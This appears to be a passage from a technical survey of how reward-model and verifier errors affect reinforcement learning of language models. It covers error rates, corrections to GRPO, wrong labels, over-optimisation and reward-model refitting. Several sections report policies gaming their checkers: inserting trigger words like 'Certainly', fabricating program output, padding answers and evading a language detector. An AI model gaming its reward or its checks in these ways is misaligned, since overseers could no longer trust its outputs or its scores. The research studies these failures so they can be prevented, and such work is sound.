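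After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues warn that the negative one partly reflects the compressed model, which they built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

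High reward variance doesn't help if the differences in reward are wrong. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in inferred reward, but it did not produce the largest gains in true reward because it was inaccurate.

Initial reward variance also doesn't explain Shang and colleagues' beneficial error. In the three-response example, scoring the mediocre response −1 lowers the initial variance from 0.71 to 0.36. Training on the true rewards is slow because the variance later falls to about 0.03, once the policy writes the mediocre response 98% of the time.

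### When an error can help

Whether an error helps depends on which response it affects. In the three-response example, giving −1 to the mediocre response speeds up learning, but giving −1 to the best response leads the policy to settle on the mediocre one. A designer who could reliably tell these two responses apart would already know most of the true reward. Ordinary reward-model training does not steer errors towards mediocre responses and away from good ones.

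The error must also leave the best response with the highest inferred reward, and the policy must generate that response often enough for training to find it. Even then, the error only speeds up training, because training on the true reward would reach the same response in the orthogonal case given enough time. Training on the true reward also avoids the risk of permanent failure when good and mediocre responses are alike.

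The effect of a reward model's errors also depends heavily on the policy. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. One of the 13, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of test pairs correctly, which was about average for the group. These are the changes in true reward it produced:

| Policy | Change with internlm2-1_8b-reward | Largest gain with any of the 13 |
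|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.457 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.257 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.374 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.281 |

Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward was the best for training one policy but made another much worse. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won only 0.9% of comparisons with its original version, as judged by a GPT model. RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 77.8% of the test pairs correctly, yet it raised the same policy's true reward by 0.403. A plausible explanation is that internlm2-1_8b-reward overrates some bad responses that only certain policies produce, though Shang and colleagues do not investigate the cause. They propose a harm-aware form of ranking accuracy that takes into account the policy the reward model will train.

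## How much reward error training tolerates

The effect of reward errors is easiest to measure when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, because an experimenter can start from accurate scores and flip some of them at a chosen false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR). Most of these experiments train language models on mathematics or code, where the scorer is often a fixed rule, such as matching the reference answer or passing a set of tests, and not a learned network. Researchers call training with such rules *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Rules can also give wrong scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3.

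### The signal that survives

The earlier checker, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, shrinks the gap between their average rewards from 1 to 0.7. In general, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap is

$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

Statisticians call $J$ *Youden's index*. The policy gradient depends only on differences in reward, so if the algorithm does not rescale the rewards, the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to $J$ times its size.

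GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and the noise changes that too. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are correct. The true rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The observed rewards average $m = \text{FPR} + Jp$ and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* derives the fraction of the gradient that remains:

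$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

For the example checker, this gives:

| Share of answers that are correct | Fraction of the gradient that remains |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.36 |

Reward errors harm training more on hard questions, because wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones. If the policy gets a question right 5% of the time, a checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept, out of 1,000 answers, 40 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 70% of the rewarded answers are then wrong.

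### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that noise of this kind slows learning but leaves the final result unchanged. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a correct or a wrong answer to one question, and GRPO changes the share of correct answers at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

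where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is positive, $p$ rises towards 1 however noisy the checker is. If $J$ is zero, $p$ stays where it is on average, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ falls towards 0. The policy must give a correct answer at least occasionally, since $p$ cannot move away from exactly 0.

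The slowdown can be much larger than $1/J$. With a perfect checker, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as the policy improves, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation gives the few remaining mistakes more weight. False negatives remove this effect by keeping the standard deviation high. Rad and colleagues find that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ when the FNR is zero, but only as $1/t$ otherwise. Their equation implies that cutting wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes about 12 times as long with the example checker as with a perfect one.

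They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training, and these are the results afterwards:

| FPR | FNR | $J$ | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
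| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear, but the evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker, because the noisy runs ended with lower accuracy than the clean one. They may have been progressing more slowly towards the same level, but Rad and colleagues did not train for long enough to find out and leave the question open.

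*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that noise lowers the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts, which appears to contradict Rad and colleagues. However, the proof assumes a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model, which their main result and experiments don't include.

The penalty explains much of the disagreement. Suppose first that the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Noise shrinks the reward gap to $J$, so the multiplier falls to $e^{J/\beta}$. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the final accuracies are:

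| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Perfect checker | Checker with $J = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the noisy checker lowers performance by up to 15 points in this table, and extra training does not recover them. The drop is close to zero when the penalty is weak. The noise has the same effect as raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$, so a designer who knows $J$ can cancel it by setting the penalty to $J\beta$.

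GRPO's normalisation makes the formula more complicated but does not change the conclusion. When Rad and colleagues add a penalty to their own model, accuracy also settles at a level between the reference model's and 100%, and this level approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero. The two theories therefore agree when they make the same assumption about the penalty.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra computation makes up for noisy rewards. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and increased the number of responses per question. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted, and each increase helped less than the one before. More responses make each gradient estimate more precise but don't add updates, so this result doesn't show what longer training would do.

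The two experiments also differ in which kind of mistake was worse. In Rad and colleagues' programming runs at $J = 0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives, whereas in the mathematics runs accuracy fell faster with false negatives. $J$ alone cannot explain either result, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

### Correcting for known error rates

The surrogate reward, $(\tilde r - \text{FPR})/J$, restores the gap between correct and wrong answers to 1, but GRPO's standardisation cancels this correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* avoids this either by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, or by dividing instead by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. The algorithm calculates this estimate from the variance of the group's corrected rewards, minus the variance that the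 flips are expected to add.

The second method changes how much weight questions get relative to one another. For the example checker, it multiplies the gradient by about 1.4 on questions that the policy gets right half the time and by about 2.2 on those it gets right 5% of the time. But a variance estimate from a handful of responses is rough and can be negative, in which case the algorithm replaces it with a small positive number.

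The first tests used Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with random flips at known rates. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent:

| FPR, FNR | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
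| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, and at $J = 0.7$ it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy above what the model reached with perfect rewards. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as a regulariser, but a simpler explanation is possible. With Dr. GRPO and constant error rates, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which makes the steps larger and the drift penalty relatively weaker. The same change might also have improved the run with perfect rewards.

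The next tests used learned reward models, with their scores cut at a threshold to give 0 or 1. To estimate the error rates, the experimenters set aside 20% of the training questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted how often the reward model misjudged each half. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO:

| Policy | Reward model | Estimated $J$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
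|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, one policy gained 1.5 points and the other gained 0.1.

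AceMath-7B-RM has the higher $J$, but both policies learned less from it. This may be partly because $J$ was estimated using correct answers with altered numbers, which could be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes.

Another test suggests caution about the size of the gains. With ordinary GRPO and Llama3.1-8B-ORM, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 79.1% with both parts of the method, and 72.8% with the surrogate reward alone. The surrogate reward alone should have almost no effect in GRPO, so the 3.7-point drop from the uncorrected result probably reflects chance variation between runs, and it is larger than several of the reported gains.

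Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The *backward correction* uses an unbiased surrogate reward. The *forward correction* reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the FNR. An example makes it plausible that this one rate is enough. With an FNR of 0.2, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers get a weight of −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, whatever the FPR is. With the example checker's FPR of 0.1, a wrong answer has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, so training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

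Both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics experiments by Cai and colleagues. Of the two, the forward correction led to faster learning and kept training stable under heavier noise. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate (FNR) during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule had rejected.

With a single pair of error rates for all questions, none of these corrections can fix a reward that favors wrong answers over correct ones on some questions.

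### Wrong reference answers

Mislabelled questions are a common source of this problem. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the reference answer is that 20% answer, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. For this question, $J = 1 - 0.4 - 1 = -0.4$, so training on it makes the correct answer less likely.

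Error rates averaged over a dataset don't show this. If half the questions are mislabelled in this way and the rest are labelled perfectly, the average FPR is 0.2, the average FNR is 0.5 and $J$ calculated from them is 0.3. A correction based on these averages multiplies the reward differences on every question by the same positive number, so the mislabelled half still trains the policy in the wrong direction.

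Some earlier results suggested that even a completely mislabelled dataset does little harm. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only wrong answers that the model itself had generated. They reported that its performance on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, came within 5% of what training on correct answers achieved.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match answers that differed only in format. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a program and a second language model, and inspected samples by hand.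 This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They trained the same language model again with GRPO. Training on wrong answers led to scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems than training on correct answers. It did no better than rewarding the model for putting any final answer in a box. Much of the apparent benefit of wrong answers may therefore come from learning the expected format. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the policy trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

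The policy learned the wrong answers easily because they were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Using random integers as reference answers was even more harmful and left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

The drop in score grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction by Cai and colleagues. They gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which a designer would normally have to estimate. None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO on clean data. This is what we would expect from the example with averaged rates.

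Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five language models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. Training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. The forward correction did not consistently help here either, and on one model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

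### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

When rewards are flipped at random, the policy can get more false positives only by giving more wrong answers. Persistent errors, however, depend on the content of the response, and the policy can learn to produce that content. A learned reward model's errors are persistent, so experiments with random flips are a poor guide to the harm those errors can do.

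Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers for up to 500 steps. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built specific errors into the checker:

| Error in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
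| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower at first, then learning resumes |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

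The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the checker rejected English, its FNR was initially close to 1, which makes $J$ close to 0. Qwen3-1.7B-Base then switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive words that made the language detector err, and correct answers earned rewards again. A policy cannot avoid the false negatives if the checker rejects every answer on some subject, so it learns nothing about that subject.

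When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of training. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so GRPO had hardly any differences in reward to learn from. The policy stopped improving while its answers were still mediocre, but it kept the arithmetic skills that had made them approximately right.

The two keywords had different effects because policies rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of an ordinary solution, while policies rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. When the conditional advantage was negative, accuracy collapsed if the trigger was common at the start, but rare triggers tended to disappear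 during training.

The initial value of $J$ did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, so that it covered only numbers on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial FPR and raised $J$, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A one-sided range probably trains the policy to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

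Training tolerated more reward error when it occasionally used a perfect checker. Using the checker at every tenth step prevented most of the harm from errors that had only stopped accuracy from rising. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### The base model and the length of training

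Even with the same kind of wrong labels, some language models tolerate far more of them than others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on three subjects. They replaced a share of the reference answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer, mostly using 2,048 questions per run:

| Model and subject | Effect of wrong labels |
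|---|---|
| Qwen on mathematics and science | Kept its gains with up to 70% wrong |
| Llama on mathematics and science | Learned less from 50% wrong |
| Qwen on graph problems | Learned less from 50% wrong |

When 30% or fewer of the labels were wrong, most combinations stayed close to their results with clean labels. This is more favourable than Zhu and Kang's results, although both studies used wrong answers the models themselves had produced. Part of the difference comes from how the results are compared, because a model can keep most of its improvement over the untrained version and still be several points behind a model trained on clean labels. Rahman and colleagues also left out every question that the model initially got right in all 16 attempts or in none.

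Rahman and colleagues attribute the tolerance to pretraining. Qwen was pretrained on much more mathematics than Llama was, but graph problems are rare in pretraining data. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of the share of wrong labels, which suggests that the model was memorising the answers. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's reasoning also often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

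They then tried to make Llama-3.2-3B more tolerant before reinforcement learning by training it on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions with explicit reasoning. With 70% wrong labels, this version improved during reinforcement learning, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. A version trained on the worked solutions without the further pretraining did not improve meaningfully at this noise level. So the difference between Qwen and Llama is not fixed, and a result from Qwen on mathematics, the combination used in many of these experiments, may not hold for another model or subject.

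Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, offer an explanation for how a policy can learn even when most of its labels are wrong. They distinguish *inactive* wrong labels, which the policy never produces, from *active* ones, which it sometimes produces. An inactive label gives every response in the group a reward of 0, so GRPO gets no gradient from the reward. Only active wrong labels train the policy towards a wrong answer.

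Correctly labelled questions can also help with the mislabelled ones, because the same network answers both. A better method for solving equations raises the probability of the correct answer even where the label is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' simplified model, correct answers gain ground as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\kappa G_c}{\kappa G_c + G_n}.$$

$\kappa$ measures how much learning carries over from correctly labelled to mislabelled questions, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on the two groups. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the limit is one third. A model that already performs well on the subject might have a higher $\kappa$, which would fit Rahman and colleagues' results, though neither study tested this link.

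Other questions helped most early in training. With half the labels wrong, Qwen3-4B-Base at first improved about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, but later its progress on the mislabelled ones lagged behind. Yang and colleagues use the early phase to repair the labels. They replace a question's label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been growing more frequent and has also been the most common over training so far. Over noise levels from 10% to 90%, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 points with active ones.

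Inactive labels also reduced accuracy. In runs with 800 questions, average accuracy was 44.5% with 10% inactive labels and 36.1% with 50%. The lost training data may account for some of this drop. The drift penalty may also contribute, because it continues to pull the policy back towards the reference model on questions where the reward has no effect.

A short training run therefore exaggerates the harm from random flips when $J$ is positive, because the policy has not yet caught up. But it can hide the harm from wrong labels or a trigger that the policy can learn, because the policy may still be improving when the experiment ends.

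## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

Unlike the triggers that Egashira and colleagues built into their checker, such as "python", a learned reward model's triggers are unintended, and they occur mostly in kinds of response that its training data hardly cover. Policy-gradient training makes high-scoring responses more common, so it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model's average error on the policy's responses then grows, although its weights stay the same.

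Suppose 1% of the responses in a test set are padded, and the reward model overrates those by 2 but scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the test set is 0.02. The initial policy also pads 1% of its responses, and the error raises the advantage of each by almost 2. Training therefore makes padding more common. Once the policy pads half of its responses, the average error is 1, which is 50 times the test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this loss of accuracy from the training data to the optimised policy's responses a reward-model generalisation gap.

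### Selection favours overrated responses

Random errors alone make the top-scored response look better than it is. Suppose a policy writes several responses that all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score:

| Responses compared | Average score of the top response | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|
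| 4 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0 |

Usually the true rewards vary too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the error is independent of the true reward, and both are normally distributed. If the error $e$ has a mean of zero, the expected true reward of a response with score $\hat r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \bar r + (\hat r - \bar r)\,\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(r) + \text{Var}(e)},$$

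where $\bar r$ is the average true reward. With standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the error, the fraction is 0.8. A response that scores 2 above average is then really 1.6 above average.

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so optimising the score raises the expected true reward, though by less than the score itself rises. The true reward can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that more length is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data.

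### Low test error does not guarantee a good policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analysed how much regret a policy could have when it is optimised for a reward model whose average error is measured on a fixed data distribution. Their analysis covers tasks with finitely many states and actions.

For any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret. Suppose the actions of a very bad policy make up less than 1% of the data. A reward model could give all those actions the maximum reward and score everything else correctly. Its average error would be under 1% of the reward range, yet it would give the bad policy the highest possible reward.

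If the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But an action that makes up a share $p$ of the data can have an error as large as the average error divided by $p$. If an action appears once in a million examples, an average error of 0.0001% of the reward range still allows that action's error to be as large as the whole range. Penalising drift from a reference policy does not remove the problem in general. These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low test error can still be disastrous, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

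*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the initial policy may not keep the reward model accurate. The analysis is for a network that cannot represent the true reward exactly. Training such a network finds the best approximation for the responses in its data, and the best approximation for the current policy's responses is generally different. Even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, the gradient is therefore slightly wrong after the first policy update, and the policy may never reach the optimum.

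### When a divergence penalty cannot help

The drift penalty in language-model training is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. The penalty is meant to keep the policy producing responses that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how often the reference policy produces responses whose scores have extreme errors.

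An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of errors above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Suppose a new policy copies the reference policy except that, with probability $10/t$, it writes a response overrated by more than $t$. This raises the average inferred reward by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The table gives the divergence it costs when the reference policy writes such responses with probability $1/t^2$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed):

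| $t$ | Probability under the new policy | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points of inferred reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so its true reward hardly rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed inferred reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high inferred reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. The result covers language models, where each token fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference policy.

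The penalty does work under stronger assumptions. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is the doubtful assumption, because a reward model that overrates padding makes larger errors on worse answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found only mildly overrated ones that Llama would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This failure therefore seems unlikely with those models, though they are old and the search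 was short. The theorem also shows only that the penalty would not exclude a harmful policy, and training might not find one.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means that the inferred reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised policies against the smaller models with PPO or *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

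With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Larger policies started out better but did not over-optimise more.

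PPO used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same inferred reward, so a safe divergence for one algorithm says little about another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data limits the achievable gain. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data contain $M$ comparisons. The gain from a divergence budget of $K$ nats is then at most

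$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If $pM$ rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the maximum gain rises by about 11%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply without establishing the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. PPO uses divergence less efficiently, so their budget is a guide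 to how the limit grows, but its exact value does not carry over to PPO.

Recent training runs range from severe over-optimisation to none. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning whose inferred reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. Responses grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward came from a language-model judge whose outputs had been calibrated as probabilities of correctness. The average inferred reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, but the run lasted only 100 steps, so over-optimisation could still have appeared with longer training.

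### Refreshing the reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta d \ln k.$$

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each further refresh helps less. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Refreshing leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss from selecting on random error.

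The experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this approach, since training their reward models on the policy's own responses made the models rank those responses more accurately. Reusing old labels does not replace collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher true reward than one pass, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

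Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old ones. Each comparison gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the initial one to write each response, the comparison counts four times as much. The refitted model should then be most accurate on the kinds of response that the policy now writes. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also reset the critic and made the current policy the new reference for the drift penalty. These are the win rates against reference summaries, as judged by the larger reward model that supplied the labels:

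| Policy | No refit | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The weighting may explain little of this improvement. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons would dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of $e^{100}$ into 1.11 and makes the refit close to ordinary retraining. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference policy while keeping the old reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain with one refit therefore came from moving the reference, though each figure is from a single run.

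A model can also label the new responses, which reduces the need for human labels. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, which did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method called SAVE. The reward model predicts the average score for each prompt, and SAVE raises the scores of responses above that average and lowers the scores of those below it. Average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%. But because these labels come from the reward model's own scores, SAVE will further raise the scores of padded answers if the model already overrates them.

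Other methods give the reward model new inputs or new samples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, and uses the policy's internal states to adapt the reward model during training. *CoRe* (2026) refits a video generator's reward model on the generator's latest samples.

### The order and frequency of updates

A reward model should usually update before the policy does, so the policy's next step uses the corrected scores. SAVE and the training loop for the distributional reward critic both work this way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same order to train a model that writes critiques. At each iteration, the model that scores those critiques first adjusts to the latest ones.

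Updating the reward model less often can work better. Ackermann and colleagues compared refits after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval gave the highest true reward. They suspect this is because the critic has to start again after each refit and gives poor advantage estimates until it has caught up. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so they may tolerate more frequent updates, but the experiment did not include them.

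### Scaling, centring and bounding the reward

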